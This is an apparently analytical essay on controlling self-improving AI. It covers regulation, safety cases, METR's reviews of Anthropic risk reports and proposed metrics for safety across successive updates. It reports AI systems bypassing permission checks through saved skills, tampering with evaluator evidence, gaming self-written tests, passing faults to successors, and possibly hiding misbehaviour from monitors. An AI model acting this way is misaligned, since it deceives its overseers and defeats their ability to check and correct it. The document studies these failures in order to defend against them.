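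IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant. It has four integrity levels, and at the highest a system in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. The 2010 edition marks "dynamic reconfiguration", in which software rearranges itself while running, as not recommended at levels 2, 3 and 4. It gives the same advice about using AI to correct faults. Engineers can still use either technique at these levels, but they should justify it in their safety plan and agree it with the assessor. At level 1 the standard makes no recommendation for or against either.

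The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models whose training is complete before approval, but not those that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap similarly distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that is still learning. Freezing a model makes all the methods above easier to apply, but its surroundings still change. A program that reads scans may get worse when the hospital buys a new scanner. Software that nobody is allowed to change also keeps its security holes.

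The FDA allows more change after approval. In 2022 Congress authorised it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, the maker should describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and to release each version only if it passes a specified test. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those versions without a new application, but it can't use the plan to change the program's purpose.

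If the plan lets each version find up to one percentage point fewer tumours than its predecessor, ten updates could lower the detection rate by ten points even though every version passed its test. Comparing each version with the one the FDA first approved would limit the total loss to one point.

The EU AI Act applies the same principle to high-risk systems that keep learning, although its duties for such systems have not yet taken effect. Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but changes the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will become inputs for its later learning.

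The regulators' two main solutions have therefore been to freeze the system or to approve a range of changes in advance. The second is the regulatory equivalent of capping an adaptive controller's gain at 12. It works when someone can state the limits and check every version they allow, or at least check the procedure that produces them. If an updater can rewrite anything, regulators have no useful range to approve.

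AI companies have tried something similar without a regulator. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk from two of its models was very low, and that this assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope. Such an argument saves work only if developers find it easier to tell whether a new model is within that scope than to assess the model from scratch.

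### Safety cases, and one from the frontier

Safety engineers usually present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The author states a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and supports each with analysis or test results. A critic can then challenge a particular step, and engineers who change the system can look up which claims depended on the part they changed.

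A safety case can also create false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. Engineers had added the refuelling equipment years after the original design. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the plane's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had assumed that a plane with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated writing it largely as paperwork.

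Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, is one of the most detailed arguments of this kind for advanced AI. Part of it concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It makes eight main claims about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low. Several of the claims depend on the assumptions at the start of this section:

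- The assessment describes the models as they stood on 15 July 2026. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models get larger.
- It considers eight routes to disaster, such as sabotaging safety research or corrupting the training data of later models, and claims that this list is sufficient.
- It uses experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in these ones.
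- It claims that the models are unlikely to be good at evading the methods Anthropic uses to check them, but accepts that they may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The last claim supports much of the rest. Finding no misbehaviour is good evidence that there is none if the model can't hide it, but much weaker evidence if it can. Anthropic also expects a misaligned model to try something harmful more than once, which would give its monitors several chances to catch it. If monitors have a 10% chance of noticing each of 30 attempts, they have a 96% chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). This calculation assumes that the chances are independent. If all 30 attempts use the same gap in the monitoring, the monitors may notice none of them.

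Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

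This criticism is serious even though METR agreed with the conclusion. An argument that a system is safe because it isn't very capable has to be made again whenever the system improves, and the company is working to improve it. Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests of whether AI can do AI research had also saturated, meaning models already score too close to the maximum for the tests to show much further progress.

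METR has found a gap between Anthropic's conclusions and its evidence before. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but largely because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic provided extensive private data, again found the catastrophic risk low, this time for the July models. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and such a threshold is of little use if the company and its reviewer can't agree on whether a model has crossed it.

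Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions. The review appeared 97 days after the date the assessment applied to, which would be quick for a chemical plant but is slow for a company whose AI systems write most of its code.

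A safety case has the most force when somebody can refuse permission if the case fails, as the offshore regulator can. Anthropic both wrote this safety case and made the decision about the models. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company's current safety policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

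Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, doubts that checking safety cases should be the priority. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, test them and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Her criticism is fair, because a well-organised argument can't make up for measurements that nobody knows how to take. But the structure of Anthropic's report helped its critics, since readers can see how much depends on the claim that models can't hide what they do. Investigators could start by testing that claim.

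### A neglected discipline or the wrong one?

Some researchers think AI safety has paid too little attention to safety engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers and concludes that the field naturally extends established work on the safety of technology. One group of these papers, for instance, deals with keeping learning agents within limits in uncertain surroundings, which is close to control theory. The review recommends that AI safety reconnect with traditional safety engineering.

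The review gives stronger evidence that AI safety and traditional safety engineering share subjects than that methods transfer between them. The most common topic was how models cope with noisy or unusual data, which resembles the older problem of making components reliable. The least common of its eight types of risk was undesirable behaviour, for which the leading examples are papers on corrigibility and on agents that modify their own code. So the literature was most like traditional engineering where the systems it studied were most like traditional ones. The search also ended in November 2023 and mostly excluded work that was not peer-reviewed, so it missed most of the research on today's agents.

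Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) take the opposite view in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that standard engineering methods were made for a different kind of machine, one with a well-defined environment and code that people write. They designed a system that starts from a small program and keeps rewriting itself as it learns. To keep it within its designers' limits, they barred it from rewriting certain parts, including the part that manages its motivations.

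That remedy is ordinary safety engineering, since it freezes the part on which everything else depends. But in the design, outside operators cannot control the system directly. They can give it only indirect instructions, which it evaluates using what it already knows. Fixed motivations might keep such a system working toward its original goals, but they wouldn't help people who discovered that those goals were wrong.

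Recent incidents support the first view more than the second. The September breach at OpenAI went through DNS, a route that security engineers have known about for decades and a careful hazard analysis should have included. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, an STPA team could have asked what would happen if supposedly isolated agents could reach one another. The team would not have needed to predict how the agents would organise themselves. Engineers could have applied these methods without new theory, and the separation of the two disciplines may be partly why they didn't.

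The second view is stronger when the question is how a trained model will behave after its next update. Fault trees need failure rates that remain valid after the update, and 3,000 clean trials are evidence only about the version that passed them. Runtime assurance needs neither the failure rates nor the trials, but it requires knowing the point of no return. Engineers can calculate that point for a lorry from its speed and brakes, but nobody yet knows which quantities to measure for a model that helps build its successor.

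## What research on controlling such systems would cover

To keep control of a system that helps build its successor, researchers would have to work out what to measure, which parts must stay out of the system's reach, and how to undo a change that later versions have inherited. Russell and colleagues outlined some of this work in 2015, when they divided research on reliable AI into verification, validity, security and control.

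Verification means proving that a system has certain properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means making sure that those are the properties people need ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system, and control means being able to correct it once it is running. A typical proof shows that if the system's surroundings satisfy an assumption φ, its behaviour will satisfy a requirement ψ. The proof is no help if φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues illustrate a failure of validity with a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can meet this requirement by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

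In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) has three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and control, which it defines as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. It makes verification and validity steps in development and moves self-modification to control, beside corrigibility. In 2015 self-modification was mainly a problem about proofs, but the *Consensus* treats it partly as a question of whether recursively self-improving systems keep their goals.

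The *Singapore Consensus* also calls for a numerical measure of how far a system is under meaningful human control. This would be valuable, but the document overstates the difficulty of control by stating that a controller generally must be at least as complex as the system it controls. Under Ashby's law, an off switch can be simpler than the system it stops, provided that it always leads to a safe state.

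Both agendas mostly treat a system as something that people build, check and then watch. Two surveys from 2026 instead consider a system that keeps changing. Gong and colleagues sort the problems by where a change occurs: in an agent's notes and tools, a model's weights, the evaluator, the hardware or the updater. Pu and colleagues sort them by what must hold after a change, namely that the improvement is real, the system still respects its constraints, and people can still oversee it. The 2015 scheme classes a skill corrupted by an attacker as a security problem, but it does not require anyone to check whether the corrupted skill is still there ten versions later.

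Pu and colleagues also distinguish between direct evidence from self-improving systems, evidence from related systems, and untested proposals. Research on control includes all three, and much of the advice about revised updaters is still untested.

### Four things to measure

Gong and colleagues propose measuring safety in a single version, an accepted update, a series of updates and a line of successors. Their example is a coding agent that finds a workaround for a permission check. The workaround becomes a saved skill and may then pass to a model trained on the agent's work. The numbers below are invented.

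Researchers give version 7 of the agent 1,000 tasks in which it could bypass a permission check, and it does so in 4, a measured risk of 0.4%. This figure is useful only if they also report which tasks they used, how many chances the agent had to fail, and how uncertain the result is.

Version 8 has saved the workaround and bypasses the check in 60 of the same tasks. The risk added by the update is

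Δ*r* = *r*(*S*ₙ₊₁; *J*₀, *E*₀) − *r*(*S*ₙ; *J*₀, *E*₀)

where *S*ₙ and *S*ₙ₊₁ are the versions before and after, and *J*₀ and *E*₀ are an evaluator and an environment that stay the same for both tests. Here Δ*r* is 6.0% − 0.4%, or 5.6 percentage points. If version 8 had come with a new evaluator that noticed only half of the bypasses, and the researchers had used it for the second test, the increase would have looked like 2.6 points.

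The formula doesn't show what caused the increase. Chance is an unlikely cause, since it would rarely produce a difference of more than about 1.5 points in 1,000 tasks. But the update may have included a new language model as well as the skill. To separate the two, the researchers can run another copy of version 7 that gets the new language model but can't save skills. If this copy bypasses the check in 44 tasks, the language model accounts for 4.0 points of the increase and the skill for the other 1.6. Gong and colleagues define the effect of an update mechanism in this way, as the average difference between matched runs with the mechanism working and with it frozen.

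The fault may also be older than the update. If the researchers wrote the bypass test only after version 8 appeared, they need to run it on saved copies of earlier versions before blaming the update.

To check whether the evaluator favours risky changes, developers can subtract the average risk of all the drafts it receives from the average risk of those it accepts. If an updater proposes two drafts with harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%, and the evaluator always picks the riskier one, the difference is 30 − 20 = 10 percentage points. In the earlier example of 20 drafts a round, where selection raised the chance of an unsafe shortcut from 5% to 64%, the difference was 59 points. Developers can calculate this only if they keep the rejected drafts and test them too.

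Suppose the agent uses its skill more and more, and the bypass rate reaches 12% in version 12, then falls to 1% in version 13 after somebody deletes the skill. Comparing only versions 7 and 13 would show an increase of 0.6 points and miss the rise and fall in between. Over a run of updates, researchers therefore also need to record the highest risk, the time to the first failure, how long the unsafe behaviour lasted and how long the repair took. They should also report rates and counts separately. If the rate stays at 6% while the agent's workload grows from 1,000 such tasks a day to 5,000, the number of daily bypasses rises from 60 to 300.

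Testing updates one at a time can also miss problems that arise only when updates are combined. One update might let the agent keep passwords in its memory, and another might let it share its memory with other agents. If engineers test each update separately on version 7, both may pass, even though together they could expose the passwords to other agents. Gong and colleagues list this as an open problem, because nobody knows in general which safety properties still hold when several safe updates are combined.

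Finally, the company trains a new model on the agent's logs from versions 8 to 12. The model bypasses the check in 30 of 1,000 tasks, although it has no skill file. It may have learned the habit from the logs or found the same workaround independently. To test this, the researchers can train a second model on the same logs with the bypasses removed. If that model bypasses the check in only 4 tasks, the first model probably learned the habit from the logs. For a family of successors, Gong and colleagues suggest recording how many descendants have the fault, how many generations it has reached and how long it took anyone to notice. Untested descendants belong in a separate list from those that passed.

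### A shortcut that became unsafe later

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the first part of this example in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They started with programs that correctly checked permission before every protected action, and had language models edit them repeatedly to make them more efficient or clearer. After one edit, a program saved the result of a check and repeated the check only when a version number changed. The edited program passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that permission could also depend on a grant from elsewhere, which the grant's owner could withdraw without changing the version number.

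After the change, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol acted without permission. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to fail to complete permitted work. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did all the original, unedited programs.

The failures persisted when the system used old test scores to choose which program to run. After six more rounds of editing, 22 of 72 runs were still using an unsafe program. Retesting only the program that the language model would edit next fixed none of the 22. Retesting the program that would run fixed all 22 on the main tests, though two were still unsafe on a separate set of tests.

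This is direct evidence about self-improvement with a fixed updater, because the language models that did the editing never changed. It also shows a weakness in the update measure. Under the old rules, saving the result of the check added no risk, so Δ*r* would have been zero. A fixed environment makes versions comparable but hides dangers that appear when the world changes. Researchers therefore need to keep the old tests, add new ones and run the new ones on saved versions too.

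### What the system may change, and who approves it

Gong and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could be allowed to propose new skills but not to edit security tests or widen its own permissions. Finding everything that the tests depend on is difficult. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, one candidate got full marks by changing the evidence the evaluator relied on. The agent must therefore also be prevented from changing the logs and whatever writes them.

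That experiment is direct evidence that a boundary can be too narrow, but there is less evidence that a wider one would be enough. Pu and colleagues describe one system that keeps its verifier and activity recorder out of the agent's reach, and another, called L3M, in which the proof checker Lean verifies certain properties of the permissions. L3M has no proof that a whole session is safe. All such boundaries depend on ordinary access control. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) polled 53 researchers for *Expert Survey*, and access control was among the topics they rated as very important but unlikely to advance much with $10 million over two years. Only a few people rated each topic, so this is a rough guide.

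Gong and colleagues would also separate the power to propose a change from the power to approve it. A test provides evidence for the decision, but passing it should not install the change automatically. If a change affects the evaluator or the updater, its approver must be a person or system that the change cannot modify or replace. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a harmless-looking edit that lets the agent approve all later edits.

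This separation is still mostly a proposal. Pu and colleagues also recommend it, but they inferred it from cases of tampering and note that it still has to be tested once a revised updater is in use. There is direct evidence on the narrower question of what should happen when the approver rejects every replacement. Many systems then keep the current version. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined 14 cases in which the current program and both proposed replacements had failed their tests. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while going back to the original restored safety. Approval of a running version should therefore lapse when that version fails.

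If no version passes, the researchers recommend pausing, which suits an agent that edits files better than it would suit the hospital.

### Keeping the evaluator independent

Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents wrote the tests for their own updates. The agents kept passing these tests while their performance on hidden ones got worse. When the researchers accepted only updates that passed outside tests, fewer updates made the agents worse. This is direct evidence that the evaluator needs some independence from the agent it evaluates. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by strength, from proof checkers down to a system's unaided opinion of its own work. They find that the clearest improvements come from systems with strong evaluators.

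Adding more AI judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge misses 10% of unsafe updates. If two judges make mistakes independently, both will miss only 1%. But if 5% of unsafe updates exploit a blind spot that all the judges share, both will miss about 5.3%, and adding more judges can't reduce the share missed below 5%. Studies of language models in related settings have found that judges' errors are correlated, so using a different model or prompt doesn't guarantee independence.

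Even a good test wears out with use. If an updater tries enough drafts, a bad one will eventually pass by luck. One solution is to set a limit on the total chance of error and divide it among all the attempts. For example, an engineer might allow attempt *n* an error chance of

0.05/(*n*(*n* + 1))

These chances add up to at most 0.05 however many attempts there are, including rejected drafts, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. Showing that a draft fails less than once in 1,000 trials then takes about 3,700 trials without a failure for the first attempt, about 12,200 for the hundredth and about 16,800 for the thousandth. So the number of trials needed for each test grows slowly, even over thousands of attempts.

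This calculation assumes new test cases each time. Other rules reuse one set of cases but let the updater see only whether a draft passed. In experiments reported in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), one such rule reduced the share of wrongly accepted updates from as much as 20.7% to zero. These rules protect against lucky passes and overused test cases, but they can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing, such as the thermostat's hallway test.

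People will sometimes want to change the evaluator, for example to cover a newly discovered danger. They can then run the old and new evaluators on the same saved versions of the system. If the two evaluators give the same version different scores, they have different standards.

### Tracing a change and undoing it

To trace an inherited fault, investigators need a record of each update's source, test results and approver, the permissions it changed, and what the system later built from it. Such records tend to have gaps because agents rewrite their experience as they store it. An agent might combine ten logs into one skill without noting which log a particular instruction came from.

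Small gaps in the records add up over generations. Suppose the system uses each item to make three new ones, and the records capture 95% of these links. After five generations, a faulty skill has 243 descendants in the latest generation. Investigators could trace only about 77% of them through an unbroken chain of records (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77) and would miss about 55.

Reading the items themselves may not fill the gaps. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which a model passed on a trait through training data that never mentioned it. The *Singapore Consensus* suggests marking a model's weights so that investigators can recognise it later, but leaves open whether such marks survive further training. All this evidence comes from related systems. For branching families of successors, researchers mainly have a proposal to plant a known fault, let the versions divide and merge, and see whether investigators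 can reconstruct the fault's route.

Undoing a fault is harder than finding it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes stopping a harmful event from recovering from it. Recovery requires evidence about what the event left behind, and anyone who reports a recovery should state which parts of the system they checked. These checks matter because faults can persist. In the experiments on inherited faults, an insecure instruction survived further evolution on clean tasks. In a related experiment that Pu and colleagues cite, a corrupted skill kept working after researchers deleted the record it came from.

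Restoring an earlier version doesn't always solve the problem either, since a version that passed the old tests may fail under new rules, as in the experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Engineers should therefore choose which version to restore by its results on current tests.

Gong and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how much of a fault's effect a repair removes. Researchers save a clean version of the system, introduce a fault and let the system update itself. They then remove the source of the fault and test which effects remain. Next they repair the system and let it continue improving, to see whether the fault returns. With the coding agent, they could delete the original log first, then the skill, and then retrain the model, measuring the bypass rate after each step.

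The last stage of the experiment, in which the repaired agent continues to improve itself, is easy to leave out. The agent may meet the same obstacle again, and may save the same workaround if the evaluator still rewards it. Pu and colleagues note that the literature contains little evidence on repairs followed by further self-improvement, so for now this experiment is mostly a proposal.

### Two updaters, one starting point

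Suppose an agent's original updater raises the agent's score from 40 to 50, and a revised updater then raises it to 65. The revised updater gained 15 points instead of 10, but this may be because it started with a better agent. To compare the two updaters fairly, researchers have to go back to the version that scored 50 and let the original updater continue from there. If the score also reaches 65, the revision made no difference to it.

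Pu and colleagues set out this paired experiment. Both runs start from the same agent with the same memory, and get the same tasks, permissions and computing budget. Neither updater may change during the comparison. The researchers then test the resulting successors on a shared set of tasks that neither updater has used.

Researchers would need to account separately for the computing time spent finding the revised updater. If finding and testing it took 1,000 hours and each use saves 20 hours, it would take 50 uses to recover that time.

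Few studies make this comparison. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies of self-improving systems and found 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure. Of these, 23 reported some relevant comparison, but only 4 ran the earlier and later procedures from identical starting points with equal budgets. There is direct evidence that a revised updater can produce better successors, but it covers only how well those successors do their tasks. The clearest evidence comes from the hyperagents whose editing skills carried over to grading mathematics.

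The effects on safety and human control are much less clear. Pu and colleagues reviewed six systems that revise and reuse their updaters, including Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine. They found more direct evidence that capability improved than that constraints still held and people could still intervene. The study of one of the six, MetaRSI, compared updaters with matching starting points and budgets, but it described the system's safeguards and did not test them. The experiments on inherited faults don't fill this gap, because they compared different sets of tasks, not an original updater with a revised one.

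Researchers have to measure capability, constraints and intervention in the same runs, because separate studies wouldn't be enough to work out how often all three requirements hold together. If each holds in 90% of runs, all three might hold together in anything from 70% to 90% of them. Pu and colleagues would count a run as a failure if any essential requirement fails at any scheduled check, so an agent that leaks private data in version 5 would fail even if versions 1 and 10 were clean.

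For the coding agent, both runs could start with the workaround already in its skill library. The researchers would count how many updates each updater needs to remove it, and check whether it comes back. They would also order the agent to stop while it has tasks running on other agents and actions queued, then record how long everything takes to stop and whether anything continues. Pu and colleagues suggest giving such orders at the same stage of work before and after the updater changes. None of the studies they reviewed reports results from such a test on a revised updater.

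The experiment would take a lot of computation. Suppose the original updater removes the workaround in 80% of runs and the revised one in 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 40 complete runs with each updater. If each run lasted 80 iterations, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, they would need 6,400 iterations in total. Of the 90 studies in the audit whose authors describe their systems as recursively self-improving, only 22% evaluated two or more repeats of the full process.

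## Whether the problem is under-studied, and why

The lack of tests on agents that revise their own updaters may be a sign of neglect, or it may only show how new such agents are. The case for neglect runs as follows:

1. Keeping a complex, adaptive or self-improving system under human control is a different problem from making one version of it safe.
2. The problem is important.
3. Older fields have not already solved it.
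4. Researchers put little effort into it, given how important it is.

There is a serious objection to each of these claims.

### Objections to the case

Much of the research that would help is not labelled as work on this problem. A better way to detect deception, for instance, should work on a successor as well as on its predecessor, so a critic could say that ordinary AI safety research already covers the problem. The boundary of the problem is also unclear. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, one of whom pointed out that any AI system involves some intelligence and some automatic optimisation of code.

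But some failures appear only when a system changes. For example, editing weakened permission checks, and agents passed insecure instructions on to later versions. Someone who studied only the original programs, or only the language model, would have missed both failures. So part of the problem is separate from general AI safety, and the rest falls within it.

The problem's importance is also open to doubt because recursive self-improvement may stall. Chen and colleagues describe formal results suggesting that a system which revises only itself can't make the leap Good imagined, and that models trained only on their own output get worse without a steady supply of outside information. In 16 of the 25 interviews, researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth. These are good reasons to distrust the most dramatic forecasts, but weaker reasons to neglect control. The agents that attacked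 Hugging Face didn't need to rewrite themselves to do so, and, as Chen and colleagues note, none of the formal results limits what self-improvement can do while people supply the direction, which is roughly how AI companies work now.

Adaptive control, which has decades of proofs and repairs behind it, is the clearest counterexample to the claim that the whole problem has been neglected. Software engineers have a similar field. In 2001 IBM called for "autonomic" computer systems that would manage themselves, and its engineers later described a loop in which one program monitors another, analyses what it finds, plans a change and carries it out. A news website built this way might detect that its pages take four seconds to load, then add servers or send readers the text without the pictures. Researchers on self-adaptive software have met annually since 2006. They study how to give guarantees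 about a program that changes while it runs, and how to keep people involved.

In most of this work, people write the goals and the list of possible changes in advance, and the part that manages the changes stays fixed. In 2007 Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee of Imperial College London proposed a design with an extra layer that makes new plans when the existing ones fail, but people still set its goals. The field therefore helps a lot with adaptive systems and less with systems that can rewrite their updater or evaluator.

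Research on continual learning studies how a neural network can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Gong and colleagues point out that forgetting a skill differs from losing a safety property. A coding agent could still perform every task it has learned but stop checking permissions.

Older fields have solved a good part of the problem for adaptive systems whose limits engineers know, but much less of it for systems that change how they adapt. The claim that the problem is under-studied is plausible only for the second kind, and even there the many papers published in 2026 count against it.

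### Counting the papers

The widest count of AI safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, and that annual output rose by 312%. ETO trained a model to find the articles, using a deliberately broad definition that includes security and related concerns. The count includes some articles by mistake and leaves out work published only in Chinese and work that companies keep private.

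ETO's *AI safety* page has newer figures. It lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. In the earlier count, American authors had contributed to 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The true American total is unlikely to have fallen while the field was growing, so some of the difference probably comes from changes in the data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of where authors work.

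*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers only three leading machine-learning conferences, but it runs to 2026. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted by the conferences since 2019 and classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure includes only two of the conferences. In 2023, when ETO's first count ends, the share was about 1.5%, so the two sources' figures are closer than they seem.

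AI safety as a whole is therefore getting harder to call neglected, at least at these conferences. The picture for the narrower problem is different. The analysis divides safety papers into 17 subjects, and self-improvement isn't one of them. These are the closest:

- scalable oversight, or helping people supervise systems whose work they can't fully check (164 papers)
- monitoring (53)
- multi-agent safety (45)
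- agent foundations, the theory of how ideal agents reason and act (27)
- control, here meaning ways to contain a model that may be working against its developers (9)

Together they total 298 papers, or 0.5% of those the conferences accepted. Most of these papers probably don't deal with updates or successors, while some papers listed under other subjects do. The analysis also leaves out the large amount of safety research that appears only as preprints, reports and blog posts.

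Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers on self-improvement and looked at how many dealt with safety. Their group for foundations, limits and safety has 60 papers (4.8%) and is by far the smallest of five. That percentage depends partly on how they searched. They first collected 871 papers with searches that covered safety, then added 379 on other subjects, particularly evaluators. If all 60 came from the first batch, they made up 6.9% of it.

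Much of the research on evaluators is meant to make models perform better, whether or not people can still correct them. Counting all of it as research on control, on the grounds that the evaluator determines what a system becomes, would therefore be too generous. It would add 318 papers and raise the share to 30%.

| What counts as research on the problem | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, broadly defined | AI articles, 2018–2023 | 2% |
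| AI safety | Papers at two leading conferences, 2026 | 8.3% |
| Oversight, monitoring, multi-agent safety, agent foundations and control | Papers at three leading conferences, 2019–2026 | 0.5% |
| Foundations, limits and safety | Papers on self-improvement, 2024–2026 | 4.8% |
| Foundations, limits and safety, plus evaluators | Papers on self-improvement, 2024–2026 | 30% |

Going by the percentages that Chen and colleagues give for each group, about 26 of the 324 papers from before 2026 (8%) dealt with foundations, limits and safety, compared with about 34 of the 926 from the first half of 2026 (just under 4%). The number of these papers rose, but their share fell by about half. The second search makes the fall look steeper, because it favoured recent papers on other subjects. If we leave out all the papers on evaluators, the share still halves, from about 10% to 5%.

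This is the opposite of the trend at the conferences, where safety's share of all papers has been rising. Most of the papers in the 2026 surge are about making systems improve themselves, and research on keeping such systems safe has not kept up. Gong and colleagues also chart the growth in papers on self-improvement and on its safety, but they base their case for a gap on what earlier surveys left out. They argue that those surveys covered how self-improving systems work, how attackers exploit agents and whether an agent's goals survive self-modification, but not how an unsafe change gets selected, kept and passed on.

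### People and money

The number of people who work on AI safety full-time has grown much more slowly than the number of papers. A rough count in 2025, based on organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, found about 600 people in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These numbers are partly guesswork, and one reader questioned the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Olson (2026) suggested in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

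The technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, while safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. Much of that growth came from researchers outside the dedicated organisations. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the analysts' list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

The field was tiny in 2015. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, found that MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each ran on about $1 million a year, and that few of the people working on the subject were experts in machine learning. That year Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants. About 300 teams applied for a total of nearly $100 million, and 37 won about $7 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. At least one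 grant brought safety engineering into the field, since its winner, Seth Baum, planned to use fault trees to map the ways people might build a superintelligent machine.

Funding has grown since then, but it depends heavily on one source. The conference papers on safety credit Open Philanthropy 120 times and no other philanthropic funder more than 10 times, so one organisation's priorities can strongly affect what researchers study. O'Brien and colleagues called funding inadequate in 2025. They asked experts what $10 million over two years could achieve in each of 105 research areas. Funding all 105 at that rate would cost about $525 million a year. According to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), investment in AI this year is on track to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies, which means roughly $400 billion or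 more. The research would cost little more than a thousandth of that. None of these figures is specific to research on self-improving systems.

### What researchers say

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviewers invited 182 people, many because they had published on the subject or because another participant recommended them, so the 25 are not a fair sample of the profession. One author alone identified the themes in the interviews, and Claude sorted the answers to some questions into categories.

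The interviews suggest that companies and universities treat the subject differently. They are weaker evidence that it is under-studied, because people can be concerned about a risk that is already well studied. Researchers at the companies discussed recursive improvement regularly, and their leaders encouraged it. One PhD student said that anyone in a university who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

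In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement saying their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of that research. Any agreement to slow down would need a way to check that everyone was complying, and Field calls the research on such checks underfunded and undeveloped.

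Chen and colleagues reached much the same view from the literature. They found essentially no technical work on how to show that a training loop is *not* improving itself beyond an agreed limit, and suggested that this was the least-studied topic in their survey. Their search would have missed anything that companies or governments keep secret, but it adds a second kind of evidence for the gap.

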